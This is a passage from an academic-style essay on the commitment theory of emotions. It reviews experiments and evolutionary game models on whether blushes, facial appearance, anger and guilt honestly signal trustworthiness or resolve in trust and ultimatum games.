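De Jong and colleagues suggest that the partners were unsure why the other woman had defected. If she had just been playing around, she would have had no reason to blush, so the blush suggested that she knew she was doing wrong. Dijk and colleagues tested this by telling about half of their participants that the experimenters had instructed the opponent to defect. The blush helped her equally whether or not participants were told this. Dijk and colleagues think that real blushers may have harmed their standing with other behaviour, such as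 acting confused.

The blush that partners reported was almost unrelated to the one that the sensor measured (a correlation of 0.12), and the measured blush was unrelated to trust. Perhaps partners who already distrusted the defector were more inclined to see red cheeks, but De Jong and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to differences in the tone and thickness of people's skin. If they are right, a blush may be almost impossible to fake but easier to see on some faces than on others.

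Neither experiment tested whether people who blush behave better, because the researchers had decided the blushers' conduct in advance. The opponent in Dijk's experiment was a photograph with two fixed moves, and de Jong's defectors followed instructions. The researchers had also chosen all of de Jong's defectors for their fairness, so the study could not compare their blushes with those of selfish people. Testing Frank's theory requires this comparison, because if selfish people blush just as much when they cheat, blushing does not identify those with a conscience strong enough to keep them honest.

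The model even gives a reason not to trust someone who blushes after cheating. Dijk's opponent gained $2 by defecting against a cooperator. Her blush suggests that she has a conscience, but whatever guilt she felt did not outweigh $2. If a participant then entrusted her with the full $10, she would receive $30 and would have to give up $15 to share it equally. Guilt that weak would not make her do that, unless betraying someone's trust felt much worse to her than defecting, or she wanted to make amends.

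### Faces at rest

Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys (2017) reviewed the evidence in *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?* and concluded that people have a small but real ability to identify cooperators after talking to them or watching them on video. Some psychologists have claimed that people can do this even from a passport-style photograph, but the review concludes that they have a harder time with pictures. When people do succeed with pictures, they seem to rely purely on intuition.

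Foo and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions*, combined the existing studies in two meta-analyses. In the first, they tested whether people whose faces look more trustworthy are in fact more trustworthy, and found a correlation of 0.14. In the second, they tested whether individual observers judge better than chance, and found an effect equivalent to a correlation of 0.27. Observers were better at judging aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness than honesty or whether someone would return money. Foo and colleagues think this modest accuracy is unlikely to be useful in practice.

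Suppose half of people are honest, half look honest, and the correlation between looking honest and being honest is 0.14. Then 57 per cent of those who look honest are honest, compared with 43 per cent of the rest. Even a correlation of 0.27 would raise the first figure only to about 64 per cent. Both figures are below the 75 per cent accuracy that cooperators needed to earn as much as the selfish in the earlier example, where half the people were conditional cooperators and half were selfish.

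Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022), in *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, doubt that people can judge strangers even this accurately in money games. Earlier studies had reported about 55 per cent accuracy, but several of them used the same photographs, and some deliberately chose pictures that previous viewers had judged most accurately. The studies also reached conflicting conclusions. One used pictures that showed hair and found that people could judge only men, while another used pictures that did not show hair and found that people judged women better.

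Jaeger and colleagues photographed 31 trustees with neutral expressions and cropped the pictures to show only the face. In their first experiment, 131 students decided for each trustee whether to send 10 Swiss francs, which the experimenters tripled. The trustees returned 6.78 francs on average, less than the 10 francs sent.

The 56 students who saw unaltered photographs sent money 54 per cent of the time, but hardly more often to trustees who returned more. The results were about 34 times as likely if the students' trust was unrelated to the trustees' real conduct as if it was related. The students earned an average of 257 francs over the 31 rounds. They would have earned about 260 by choosing at random and 310 by never sending anything.

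They still relied on faces. The other 75 students saw pictures that the researchers had altered to look either more or less trustworthy. The odds of sending money were 2.7 times as high for the more trustworthy-looking version of the same face.

People might send money because they think it rude not to, so in a second experiment 266 students were paid to predict how much each trustee had returned. Their predictions had no detectable relation to what the trustees had done, whether the students saw the cropped faces or the full photographs.

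These results do not count against smiles or blushes, because the trustees were photographed with neutral faces to exclude the emotional expressions that Frank's theory is about. The experiments tested something closer to the old belief that character shows in the shape of the face.

### Why a face is different from a feeling

A blush comes from a feeling, so it can appear when a person lies and be absent when he tells the truth. The shape of his jaw is the same in both cases, so it could reveal at most a general tendency, and only if something linked faces to conduct.

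Genes could provide such a link, but a child can inherit an honest-looking face without inheriting honesty, so the link would be vulnerable in the same way as the green beard. Jaeger and colleagues mention other researchers who make this objection. A feature may therefore fail as a signal even if no individual can fake it.

Experience could also link faces to conduct. People whom others have always trusted because of their looks might learn to return that trust, or they might learn how easily they can get away with cheating. These effects would work in opposite directions, which might help explain why the overall correlation is so small.

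### The three signals and the three conditions

| | Does the disposition bind? | Can others see it? | Is it hard to fake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | Sometimes smilers cooperate more, even at a cost to themselves | To some extent, but people do not always act on smiles | Only moderately, and less so at high stakes |
| Blush | Untested | Untested, because nobody compared blushers' free choices | Yes |
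| Face at rest | No good evidence of a link to conduct | Hardly at all | Yes for an individual, but not over generations |

Smiles have the best evidence for the first two conditions but weak evidence for the third, which is the only condition where the evidence for blushes is strong. Blushes are also less useful because of their timing. A trustor has to decide before he knows how the trustee will behave. He can see a smile before then, but in both blushing experiments the blush came after the defection, when it could affect only the next decision. In Frank's example, the liar blushes while making his promise. To test that, researchers would have to measure blushing as people promise to return money, and then let them decide freely whether to return it.

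## Anger as a threat in bargaining

Anger makes revenge attractive when someone calculating their own gain would let the matter drop. Suppose a proposer has 9 euros to divide and offers the responder 2, and both get nothing if she refuses. Refusing cannot change an offer already made, but an angry responder refuses if making him lose 7 euros is worth more to her than 2 euros. Revenge also costs her less when the offer is lower. At an offer of 2 euros, each euro she gives up costs him 3.50, but at an offer of 4 it costs him only 1.25.

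In his talk *The Face Of Emotion* (Reed, 2014), the psychologist Lawrence Ian Reed likewise says people take revenge because it feels good. But the responder's anger works as a threat only if the proposer knows about it before he makes his offer, and at that point she has nothing to be angry about. She can get round this by making a demand in advance and looking angry as she makes it. In an example from Reed and DeScioli, a house seller responds to a low bid by throwing a tantrum, insisting on the list price and slamming the door on the way out. Alternatively, the responder may look like someone who would lose her temper. Researchers have tested both possibilities.

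### An angry face and a one-dollar demand

In *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions*, Reed, DeScioli and Pinker (2014) had proposers divide a dollar online. Before making an offer, each proposer read a demand for either 50 or 70 per cent of the money and watched a short film clip, both supposedly from the responder. The clips actually all showed the same actress, with either an angry or a neutral face. The study had 870 participants, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Angry Faces Back Up Verbal Threats, Making Them Seem More Credible*.

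The smaller demand is easy to believe, since people often refuse offers of less than half. A responder who insists on 70 cents is threatening to refuse 50 cents and get nothing. A proposer who gives in keeps 30 cents. One who offers an even split keeps 50 cents if the responder accepts and nothing if she refuses. He therefore expects to earn more by giving in only if he thinks the chance that she would refuse half is above 40 per cent.

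When the actress demanded 70 per cent, proposers offered more if she looked angry, but her expression made no difference when she demanded 50 per cent. Reed and his co-authors conclude that anger makes a doubtful threat more credible. If anger simply made proposers more generous or submissive, it should have raised offers in both cases.

The effect may instead be missing because a proposer has no reason to offer more than the responder asks for. If most proposers already gave half to a woman who demanded half, her anger could hardly have raised their offers by any mechanism.

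Proposers also offered more after seeing the angry face when the researchers told them that it belonged to a "typical responder" and not to their own partner. This result fits the commitment model less well. Proposers may infer something about responders in general from a stranger's scowl, but the model requires the angry person herself to get the better offer. If her scowl also raises offers to other people, she alone bears the loss from her refusals while they share the benefit.

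Calanchini (2016) cites a 2004 experiment in which angry negotiators also received larger concessions than those who showed other emotions. *Shall I Show My Emotions?* describes an experiment by Lelieveld and colleagues in which people conceded more to someone who was angry at their offer, but not to someone who was angry at them personally. This makes sense if people use anger to work out which offers the other side will refuse. Anger does not help a proposer, who needs the other side to agree, because people are less likely to accept an offer from a proposer with an angry face.

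### Who will get angry

The actress never had to decide whether to refuse anything, so her film clips cannot show whether angry people carry out their threats. In the working paper *Predictably Angry*, van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2014) studied responders who made real decisions. They tested the theory's assumptions that others can tell beforehand who will get angry at bad treatment and that angry people actually refuse.

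Researchers photographed and filmed 131 responders in Tilburg before telling them anything about the game. Each proposer then offered either 2 or 5 of 9 euros. All 62 responders who were offered 5 accepted, but 20 of the 69 who were offered 2 refused. Observers in Amsterdam, who were very unlikely to know any of the responders, saw pairs made up of one person who had refused the low offer and one who had accepted it, and guessed which was which. They earned 5 euros for each correct guess in four randomly chosen pairs.

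Observers who saw photographs were right 54.8 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The published version, *Predictably Angry* (2017), gives the advantage as 10 per cent over random guessing, or about five percentage points. Observers who saw silent video clips were right 51.7 per cent of the time, which could easily be luck.

This accuracy is too low to change what a selfish proposer should do in this game. He keeps 4 euros if he offers 5, and 7 euros if he offers 2 and the responder accepts, so offering 5 earns him more on average only if the chance that the responder refuses 2 is above 43 per cent. Of the 69 responders, 29 per cent refused. Suppose that everyone looks either fierce or mild, and that 54.8 per cent of refusers look fierce but only 45.2 per cent of accepters do. Fierce-looking responders then refuse 33 per cent of the time and mild-looking ones 25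 per cent, so the proposer should offer 2 euros to both. Judgments based on appearance would have to be right about 65 per cent of the time before he had a reason to offer fierce-looking responders more.

Where proposers can choose among many possible splits, a small difference in risk might still get a fierce-looking responder a slightly better offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen think it is enough if committed people sometimes receive better proposals, but this has to happen often enough to make up for what they lose by refusing. If proposers offered 5 euros to everyone who looked fierce and 2 to everyone else, refusers would average 2.74 euros, because they would get nothing whenever they looked mild. Accepters would average 3.36, because they would look fierce nearly as often and would take the 2 euros when they did not. Refusers would catch up only if appearances were right 62.5 per cent of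 the time.

The photographs may contain more information than the observers used. Someone who always picked the less symmetrical face as the refuser would have been right 69 per cent of the time, above both thresholds. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that disturbances in development may cause both an uneven face and weaker control over angry impulses. They examined several facial traits in a small group, so the 69 per cent figure may well be lower in a new sample, although they found a similar pattern among the 28 responders in their pilot study.

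The evidence that anger caused the refusals is also weaker than the title suggests. Software measured how angry 25 of the responders looked in the first five seconds after they saw the low offer. The six refusers among them looked angrier than the 19 accepters, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.171). For the other 44 responders, the researchers estimated anger mainly from facial asymmetry. With these estimates included, refusers were significantly angrier, and observers identified the angriest refusers from photographs 61.8 per cent of the time. However, the estimates largely reflect asymmetry itself, so they provide little evidence about whether anger connects the face with the refusal. In the published abstract, the researchers do report that anger at a low offer is associated with rejection.

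Results from a second game suggest that people can also refuse low offers on principle while calm. Responders said in advance which offers they would accept, and their answers counted if the researchers drew this game for payment. Of the 62 people who had received the generous offer in the first game, 28 (45 per cent) said they would refuse a split that gave them 2 euros, compared with 29 per cent of those who actually faced such an offer. If anger were the main reason for refusing, we would expect more refusals from people actually facing the offer. The comparison is rough, because the two groups had just had different experiences. Observers could not tell the calm refusers from accepters.

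### Feigned anger

Reed said his team was surprised that the actress's expression worked "even though it was literally faked", but in his talk the same year he called such expressions difficult to fake. He said that deliberate and spontaneous expressions depend on separate nerve pathways, and that no more than 10 to 15 per cent of people can move certain facial muscles without feeling the emotion, or keep them still when they do feel it. The actress was trained to look angry, so the experiment shows that a good fake can persuade strangers when a dollar is at stake, but it doesn't show that most people could produce one.

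The Tilburg videos give a better idea of what ordinary people can do. Van Leeuwen and colleagues had asked each responder to look angry for ten seconds. The software rated those who later accepted the low offer as just as angry in these clips as those who refused it. Observers who watched the clips were right about who refused 52.4 per cent of the time, no better than chance. A deliberately angry face therefore seems to reveal almost nothing about whether someone would carry out a threat.

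*Gaming Emotions in Social Interactions* (Andrade and Ho, 2009) found that people overstate their anger when they can gain by it. Calanchini cites evidence that subordinates comply more when managers feign anger.

In a single encounter, feigning anger has an advantage over feeling it. If a proposer gives in to a demand for 70 cents, the bluffer and the truly angry responder both get 70. If he offers only half, the bluffer takes 50 cents, while the angry responder refuses and gets nothing. If proposers believe a bluffer half the time, she averages 60 cents. They would have to believe the angry responder 86 per cent of the time for her to earn as much.

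This assumes that a failed bluff costs nothing, but Côté, Hideg and van Kleef (2013) found that feigned anger can backfire in negotiations. Suppose a proposer who recognises the bluff offers only 20 cents instead of 50. The bluffer then averages 45 cents, and real anger earns more than that if proposers believe it more than 64 per cent of the time. People who punish feigned anger therefore make real anger more worthwhile, provided that they can tell the two apart.

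In the discussion after Reed's talk, Hugo Mercier argued that a lack of voluntary control does not guarantee that anger is honest, because people could still evolve to show anger without following through. He thinks the vigilance of those who see the anger keeps it honest, since they might stop responding to someone who had not followed through before. David Rand added that the ability to fake emotions should be an advantage with strangers but a disadvantage with friends. This is plausible, but such vigilance protects honest anger only where people know each other's history.

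Akdeniz and van Veelen think commitment would persist despite pretenders, because a population without commitment is not stable either. They expect an endless contest between proposers, people who are truly committed and people who fake it.

### Why people refuse low offers at all

However well people can read anger, many responders do refuse low offers. Economists often explain this by inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. In Fehr and Schmidt's model from 1999, a responder who gets less than the proposer values the outcome at

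x_R − α(x_P − x_R)

Here x_R is the responder's share, x_P is the proposer's, and α measures how much the responder minds getting less than the proposer. An offer of 2 out of 9 euros is worth 2 − 5α to her, so she refuses it if α is above 0.4.

Akdeniz and van Veelen doubt that natural selection would produce such a taste in games like the prisoner's dilemma, from which people might have carried it over to bargaining. Kin selection would give a person a fixed level of goodwill or spite towards someone else, and no fixed level explains behaviour in both of the earlier euro games. A responder who refuses 1 euro out of 4 must count each euro the proposer gets as a loss to herself of more than a third of a euro, but a trustee who returns 4 euros in the trust game must value the trustor's money more than her own.

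A fixed dislike of inequality also cannot explain why people's responses to an unequal offer depend on how it came about. *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* reports that people refuse low offers much less often when they think they are playing against a computer. They also refuse less often when the proposer's only alternative was an even more unequal split. The commitment theory explains both results. A readiness to refuse is useful only if it changes what proposers do, and it cannot change the choice of a computer or of someone who had no fairer split to offer.

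Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment by Kagel and colleagues as evidence against another explanation, that responders are upholding a norm of sharing that benefits their group. Such a norm could benefit the group because money usually does more good to those who have less of it. In the experiment, players divided chips that were worth three times as much to one player as to the other. The norm should have led proposers to hand over more chips when the responder valued them more, but they handed over fewer. The commitment theory doesn't require the group to gain, because the benefit goes to the responder herself.

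### Threats that do harm

A readiness to refuse can still help both sides. In an experiment by Ellingsen and Johannesson, one player could invest 60 kronor, which would grow to 100. The other player then proposed how to divide the 100, and the investor could accept or leave both with nothing. An investor who would accept anything should expect to get almost nothing back, so he keeps his 60. If the other player knows the investor will refuse anything under 70, she does best to offer 70 and keep 30, so both gain. When investors could threaten to reject low offers, they received higher offers and more of them invested, though promises by the other player worked even better.

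The same disposition can serve people who create nothing. Suppose a gangster will burn down a shop worth 10,000 euros unless the owner pays him 2,000. An owner who believes him pays, and the money merely changes hands. If an owner refuses, the gangster has to burn the shop, which destroys 10,000 euros and earns him nothing. He can still profit overall if enough other owners pay. Akdeniz and van Veelen note that extortion can also take money from people much poorer than the criminal. They conclude that commitment can evolve even when it harms the common good, and that we should therefore expect both good and evil in human nature.

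Partner choice limits what fierce people can gain. Suppose a fierce responder gets 2 euros from each proposer who has to deal with her and nothing from those who can go elsewhere, while a calm responder gets 1 euro from every proposer. The fierce responder then earns more only if more than half of the proposers she meets have to deal with her.

### Anger as a way to get better treatment

Other evolutionary psychologists think anger evolved to bargain for better treatment, not to bind anyone. Sell (2017) defends this view, called the recalibrational theory. An angry person harms someone, or threatens to, so that the other person will take her interests more seriously in future. If this works, the better treatment makes up for what she lost by getting angry, so she has not acted against her interest.

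This theory also explains why people get less angry at computers, since there is no point in teaching a computer respect. It fits the evidence on physical strength as well. Among American college students, stronger men were more prone to anger and reported more success in conflicts, according to *Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model*. A strong man can do more harm in a fight, so he has more to bargain with. Strength gives him no extra reason to be angry in an ultimatum game, where even the weakest responder can refuse an offer. Defenders of the commitment theory can reply that a threat of violence is more useful to someone who can carry it out, so this evidence does not decide between the two theories.

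The two sides also explain the angry face differently. Sell, Tooby and Cosmides (2014) agree that it is a signal, but argue that its particular muscle movements are not arbitrary because they make a person look stronger. *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function* combines the two ideas. Posing bodybuilders look strong but don't frighten the audience, because nobody expects them to attack. An angry face is frightening because it shows both strength and the intention to use it. The paper also objects that Reed and his co-authors do not make clear what an angry face commits a person to, and suggests that it is a certain amount of physical force.

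But the actress on film could only refuse the money, so her physical strength should not have mattered to a proposer connected over the internet. The commitment theory explains the higher offers directly. The recalibrational theory explains them only if we assume that people give way to angry faces out of a habit that makes sense when they meet in person.

The recalibrational theory also has to explain why responders refuse an offer from a stranger whom they will never meet again, and it attributes these refusals to habits from repeated bargaining. Akdeniz and van Veelen object to this kind of explanation. If two people take turns as proposer, each can keep everything on his own turn, and over time they do almost as well as if they always split equally. Repetition therefore gives a pair little reason to settle on equal splits. This objection does not refute the recalibrational theory, because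 an individual can gain from better treatment even if the pair as a whole does not.

The rival side's best reply is based on a version of the ultimatum game in which the responder can give up only her own share and the proposer always keeps his. Some people still refuse. Akdeniz and van Veelen count this against inequity aversion, because refusing makes the outcome more unequal. But it is also a problem for the commitment theory, since a threat to harm only oneself gives a selfish proposer no reason to offer more. The theory's defenders have to say that anger evolved where refusing did hurt the other side and also appears where it does not. Their opponents can then explain other one-shot refusals in the same way, as reactions that evolved under different conditions.

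To decide between the theories, we would need to know whether people with a real temper get offers good enough to make up for the money they lose by refusing others. Most laboratory games cannot show this, because proposers know nothing about the responder. Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) let proposers see which offers from other proposers a responder had accepted or refused. Responders then held out for more, so some of them were building a reputation for toughness. When proposers could not see this record, responders demanded less but still refused some offers, though they had no reputation to gain.

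## Guilt and costly apology

People scowl when angry and smile when amused, but psychologists have found no typical face or posture for guilt, so others cannot identify a guilty person by looking. O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, treats this as a difficulty for Frank, because an emotion that evolved to advertise honest intentions should be easier to see. Blushing does not solve the problem, since people also blush when praised.

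Others can still learn about a person's guilt from what it makes him do. Expecting to feel guilty can stop him from cheating, which is the effect Frank relies on, but a partner deciding whether to trust him cannot observe this expectation and learns only later that he did not cheat. Guilt that he feels after cheating makes him confess, apologise, pay compensation or accept punishment. Others can see him do these things and see what he loses by doing them.

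### Guilt about letting someone down

In earlier sections, a trustee's guilt had a fixed size. Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, propose a theory of guilt aversion, in which a trustee feels guiltier the further she thinks she has fallen short of what the trustor expected. Her payoff therefore depends on what she believes he expects. Ordinary game theory doesn't allow this, so they use psychological game theory, in which payoffs can depend on beliefs.

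In the trust game from the first section, the trustee holds 6 euros and can return 4 or nothing. Suppose she feels guilt equivalent to losing 1.2 euros for every euro by which she disappoints the trustor. If she thinks he was 75 per cent sure of getting his 4 euros, he expected 3 on average, and her guilt from keeping everything is equivalent to losing 3.6. Keeping the money is then worth 2.4 to her, more than the 2 she would have left after returning 4, so she keeps it. If she thinks he was 90 per cent sure, he expected 3.6 euros and her guilt rises to 4.32. Keeping the money is then worth only 1.68, so she returns the 4 euros.

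A trustee can feel guiltier about keeping the money if she made a promise and thinks the trustor believes it. Trust then becomes partly self-fulfilling, because she feels guiltier if she thinks he was counting on her than if she thinks he sent the money without expecting much back.

Charness and Dufwenberg tested the theory in a trust game with messages, recording promises, lies and what the players believed. Players who made promises tended to act more trustworthily, and the results fitted the idea that people try to live up to what others expect of them. The players might instead have behaved well because the experimenters could see what they did. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repetition under double-blind procedures, designed to remove that concern, which produced data statistically indistinguishable from the original. This is good evidence for the first of the three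 conditions, since people kept their promises when unobserved.

It is less clear that guilt over disappointed expectations was the reason, since people may simply dislike lying. In *Broken Promises* (2008), Charness and Dufwenberg let players send either a ready-made promise or no message. Players behaved much as they did when nobody could send messages. If people only disliked lying, a ready-made promise should have affected their behavior about as much as one in their own words. Guilt aversion could explain the difference, because a ready-made promise may raise the other player's expectations less, leaving less guilt about breaking it. The results mostly, but not entirely, supported guilt aversion.

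In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) reached the opposite conclusion. Some players who had made a promise were then paired with a different person, who had received a promise from somebody else. The new partner's expectations were just as high, but they did not make the player more generous. Vanberg concluded that people want to keep their own word, whatever the other person expects.

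Both explanations may be partly right. A person may feel guilty about disappointing hopes only if he raised them himself, and switching partners pairs him with someone whose hopes he did not raise. Later trust games suggest this, since the partner's expectations mattered only when the trustee had made the promise to that partner.

For the commitment model, the dispute matters most when people doubt a promise. A promise that nobody believes still binds someone who wants to keep her word, but not someone who only hates to disappoint people. Under either explanation, a promise only strengthens an existing conscience, and the trustor cannot tell from it whether the promisor has one.

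### Why a free apology gets exploited

Guilt felt afterwards is useful when people deal with each other repeatedly and sometimes fail to cooperate. O’Connor (2016), in *Guilt, Games, and Evolution*, gives the example of two hunters who share their meat. One is especially hungry and keeps his. His partner then keeps hers after the next hunt, he retaliates, and an arrangement that benefited both of them ends. An apology could prevent this if the apology showed that he meant to share in future.

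In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, and a 95 per cent chance of another round after each one, a game lasts 20 rounds on average. Two people who normally cooperate and forgive each other's rare slips earn about 80 each. A faker defects in every round and says sorry each time. If apologies are free and his partner always believes them, he earns 120 and she earns nothing. She would do better to ignore apologies, but then she would also lose every honest partner after his first slip.

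Suppose instead that each apology costs the apologizer 3. The faker pays after every round and ends up with 60. An honest person who slips once in a hundred rounds pays an average of only 0.6 over the whole relationship and still earns nearly 80. Any price above about 2 makes faking less profitable than honesty. Honest people and fakers pay the same price for each apology, just as honest and dishonest traders paid the same for a shop front, but fakers pay it far more often.

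A partner who can sometimes spot insincerity has the same effect. If apologies are free again, but she detects one fake apology in ten and never trusts the faker afterwards, he earns about 68. He earns less than an honest person once she detects more than about 5 per cent of his fake apologies. This threshold is much lower than the one cooperators had to meet when judging strangers, because he has to deceive the same person repeatedly. If relationships last only five rounds on average, she has to detect more than a quarter of his fake apologies. If they last two rounds on average, even perfect detection leaves him no worse off than an honest person, because he has already profited from the first betrayal.

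### When guilt can evolve

In *When It's Good to Feel Bad*, Rosenstock and O'Connor (2018) study a fuller version of this game. Their payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 are half of those above. In one round out of a hundred, players cooperate or defect by mistake. The population can contain unconditional cooperators, unconditional defectors and "grim triggers", who cooperate until their partner defects and then always defect. It can also contain guilt-prone players, who behave like grim triggers except that they apologise when they defect by mistake and forgive partners who apologise. Fakers apologise and keep defecting, and each fake apology has a fixed chance of succeeding.

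A population of guilt-prone players can keep out fakers if apologising requires a large enough sacrifice or is hard enough to fake. The harder apologies are to fake, the smaller the sacrifice needs to be, and both thresholds are lower in longer relationships. Fakers never take over for good, because plain defectors, who avoid the sacrifice of apologising, eventually replace them. But a population of defectors is always stable too, so it also matters how often guilt-prone players take over a population that starts out mixed.

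Rosenstock and O'Connor measured this with 10,000 simulations of relationships that lasted 20 rounds on average. When 95 per cent of fake apologies succeeded, guilt was most likely to spread if an apology cost 0.4, a fifth of what a player earns from one round of mutual cooperation. When 90 per cent succeeded, the best cost was 0.2. When fewer than 90 per cent succeeded, any cost made guilt less likely to spread, because guilt-prone players bore it but no longer needed the protection against fakers. For a given cost to honest players, guilt was more likely to spread when apologies cost fakers more. Fakers might face a higher cost if victims demanded extra compensation from anyone who did not seem sorry.

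This makes it less of a problem that guilt has no facial expression of its own. Guilt does not have to be plainly visible, as long as people who feel it apologise a little more convincingly than those who don't. O'Connor argues that this small difference reduces how much someone must do to make an apology credible. In her example, an employee who has stolen a cupcake might have to clean the whole factory to prove his remorse if his employer could not read his feelings at all, but only one floor if she could read them slightly.

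In the model, guilt-prone behaviour combines two habits, apologising and forgiving, and neither is much use without the other. Rosenstock and O'Connor compare this pairing to a green beard and say they do not explain how the two habits first became linked.

Apologising in this game also brings a net gain. After a slip, an honest player in the 20-round example can expect 19 more rounds, and forgiveness raises his payoff in each from 2 to 4. He loses 3 by apologising and gains 38. A patient man with no conscience would apologise too, and then behave himself for as long as the relationship was worth keeping. Costly apology therefore does not meet the first condition, because a later reward more than makes up for the loss. It gives people a good reason to feel guilty towards friends and neighbours, but it doesn't explain why anyone would return a stranger's envelope.

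### How people respond to remorse

In *Do sincere apologies need to be costly?* (2009), Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe found that people judged an apology more sincere when the person making it had borne a cost, as the models predict. A reliable signal also requires that people who make costly apologies behave better afterwards, which the study did not show.

There is some evidence that guilt itself improves later conduct. Ketelaar and Au (2003) made players feel guilty during a repeated game, and those who had been uncooperative became more cooperative. But the experimenters induced the guilt, so partners did not have to judge whether it was real.

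Courts often have to judge whether remorse is genuine. In *Empathy and the Evolutionary Emergence of Guilt*, Ramsey and Deem review research showing that a defendant's remorse makes conviction more likely, because people take it as evidence that he committed the crime, but generally leads to a lighter sentence. They also cite a finding that psychopaths, who reoffend at high rates, are the most successful at winning conditional release from prison.

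The difference in risk may help explain this. A defendant who shows remorse before the verdict risks his freedom, whereas a prisoner in front of a parole board has nothing left to admit, so he risks little by showing remorse and may be released for it. The board members will also probably never deal with him again, so they cannot discover from a second or third apology that he is insincere, as a partner in the repeated game could.

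### Guilt as self-punishment

People also punish themselves in private, where nobody receives an apology. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) simulate guilt as a penalty that lowers a player's payoff after he defects, and ask whether guilt should depend on the other player's feelings. A player with non-social guilt feels guilty whenever he defects, while a player with social guilt feels guilty only if his partner also feels guilty about defecting. Finding out what the partner feels also lowers the player's payoff.

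There are six types of player:

| Type | Feels guilty after defecting? | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Unemotional cooperator | Never defects | Always cooperates |
| Unemotional defector | No | Always defects |
| Non-social, adaptive | Yes | Defects once, then cooperates |
| Non-social, non-adaptive | Yes | Keeps defecting and keeps paying |
| Social, adaptive | Only if the partner does | Defects until it feels guilty, then cooperates |
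| Social, non-adaptive | Only if the partner does | Always defects, and pays when it feels guilty |

Suppose that in each of ten rounds a player can give up 1 point to provide his partner with 4, that he loses 1.5 points each time he feels guilty, and that he loses 0.1 each time he checks his partner's feelings. When an adaptive player with non-social guilt meets an unemotional defector, both defect in the first round. The adaptive player then feels guilty, loses 1.5 points and cooperates for the other nine rounds, although the defector never gives him anything. He ends up with −10.5 and the defector with 36. A player with social guilt notices that the defector feels no guilt, so he feels none himself and keeps defecting. He loses only 1 point, from checking ten times, and the defector gets nothing.

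Players with social guilt do well together. Two of them feel guilty after the first round, cooperate for the remaining nine, and earn 25.4 each. But a player with non-social guilt earns 25.5 when playing with one of them, because checking lowers a player's payoff and he doesn't check. Non-social guilt can therefore spread among players with social guilt. Once it has, nobody checks, so defectors can spread until players with social guilt displace them and the cycle starts again. Frank's population settles into a mixture for a similar reason.

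Guilt also has to be strong enough, because the table includes players who feel guilty and defect anyway, like the people in an earlier section whose guilt was too weak to outweigh the gain. If guilt lowers the payoff by 1.5 each time, such a player with non-social guilt earns 21 from an adaptive partner with social guilt, less than the 25.4 that two of those partners earn together. If guilt lowers it by only 0.5, he earns 31 while they earn 26.4. For adaptive social guilt to withstand this player, guilt has to lower the payoff by slightly more than cooperating does.

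Cimpeanu and colleagues found that in populations where anybody can meet anybody, social guilt spread if checking reduced payoffs only slightly, and was most common when guilt reduced payoffs about as much as cooperation did. If guilt reduced payoffs much more than that, defectors took over. Non-social guilt died out regardless of the size of these reductions.

The results changed when players interacted only with their neighbours and copied those who did well. On a grid where everyone had four neighbours, social guilt prevailed even when guilt reduced a player's payoff by up to about eight times as much as cooperating did. This held when checking hardly reduced payoffs and cooperation produced twice what the cooperator gave up. Some players with non-social guilt also survived. They became common in networks where a few players had very many connections, once cooperation produced four times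 what the cooperator gave up. In both settings, cooperative players formed clusters, so those with non-social guilt mostly met players who cooperated in return.

None of the six types shows guilt without feeling it. A type that did would get 36 from an adaptive partner with social guilt, incur no guilt penalty, and soon spread in a population where anyone can meet anyone. Checking reveals what the partner feels, just as players in the earlier section's preference models saw each other's preferences directly. The simulations therefore explain why it is worth finding out whether others feel guilty, but they assume that a partner can find out.

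### Why anyone forgives

Ramsey and Deem think that Frank misidentifies the origin of guilt. They distinguish two ways a moral emotion could evolve in his theory. In the first, people recognise the emotion from involuntary expressions, which is doubtful for guilt because it has no distinctive facial expression. In the second, people who resist the temptation to cheat gain a good reputation, which brings them more partners.

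They raise two objections to the reputation route. First, it does not explain why guilt in particular evolved, because others learn only that someone behaved well, not whether the motive was guilt, sympathy or fear. Second, keeping track of many people's reputations takes mental abilities that would have evolved only in a complex society, which would already have needed the cooperation Frank wants to explain.

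The first objection requires too much of observers, because natural selection can favour guilt if it makes people more reliable, even if nobody knows why they are reliable. But the objection does leave Frank without a reason for a new emotion to evolve where older ones might have served. Ramsey and Deem raise this point against other theories too, because guilt seems to have evolved late, requires complex thought, and is associated with depression and anxiety in people who are prone to it. They doubt that selection would have produced an emotion with these drawbacks just to reinforce sympathy and fear.

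In their own account, guilt evolved mainly to repair relationships after someone has done wrong. They ask why the group would forgive a person who confessed when it could punish him severely or take advantage of him. They answer that people already had empathy when guilt evolved. Simple forms of empathy in other animals suggest that it is older than guilt. Seeing a wrongdoer suffer distressed those around him, which dampened their anger and gave them a reason to end his suffering, if only to relieve their own distress.

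This account still has to explain how other people could see that a wrongdoer was suffering. It keeps Frank's idea of a sincere signal but replaces the facial expression with conduct. Confessing, submitting to punishment and making amends are risky and burdensome, and a person who feels no guilt has less motivation to go through with them. In a small group, people would also remember who had apologised before and then repeated the offence.

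Kurth (2023), in *An Evolutionary Account of Guilt*, objects that Ramsey and Deem's account is too vague to separate guilt from shame, and that empathy may be more relevant to the origins of shame. Their emphasis on amends is a partial answer. Psychologists commonly hold that guilt is about something a person has done and moves them to repair it, while shame is about what they are and makes them want to hide. Someone who hides does not confess or pay compensation. But the other half of their account, in which visible distress softens anger, would apply equally to shame.

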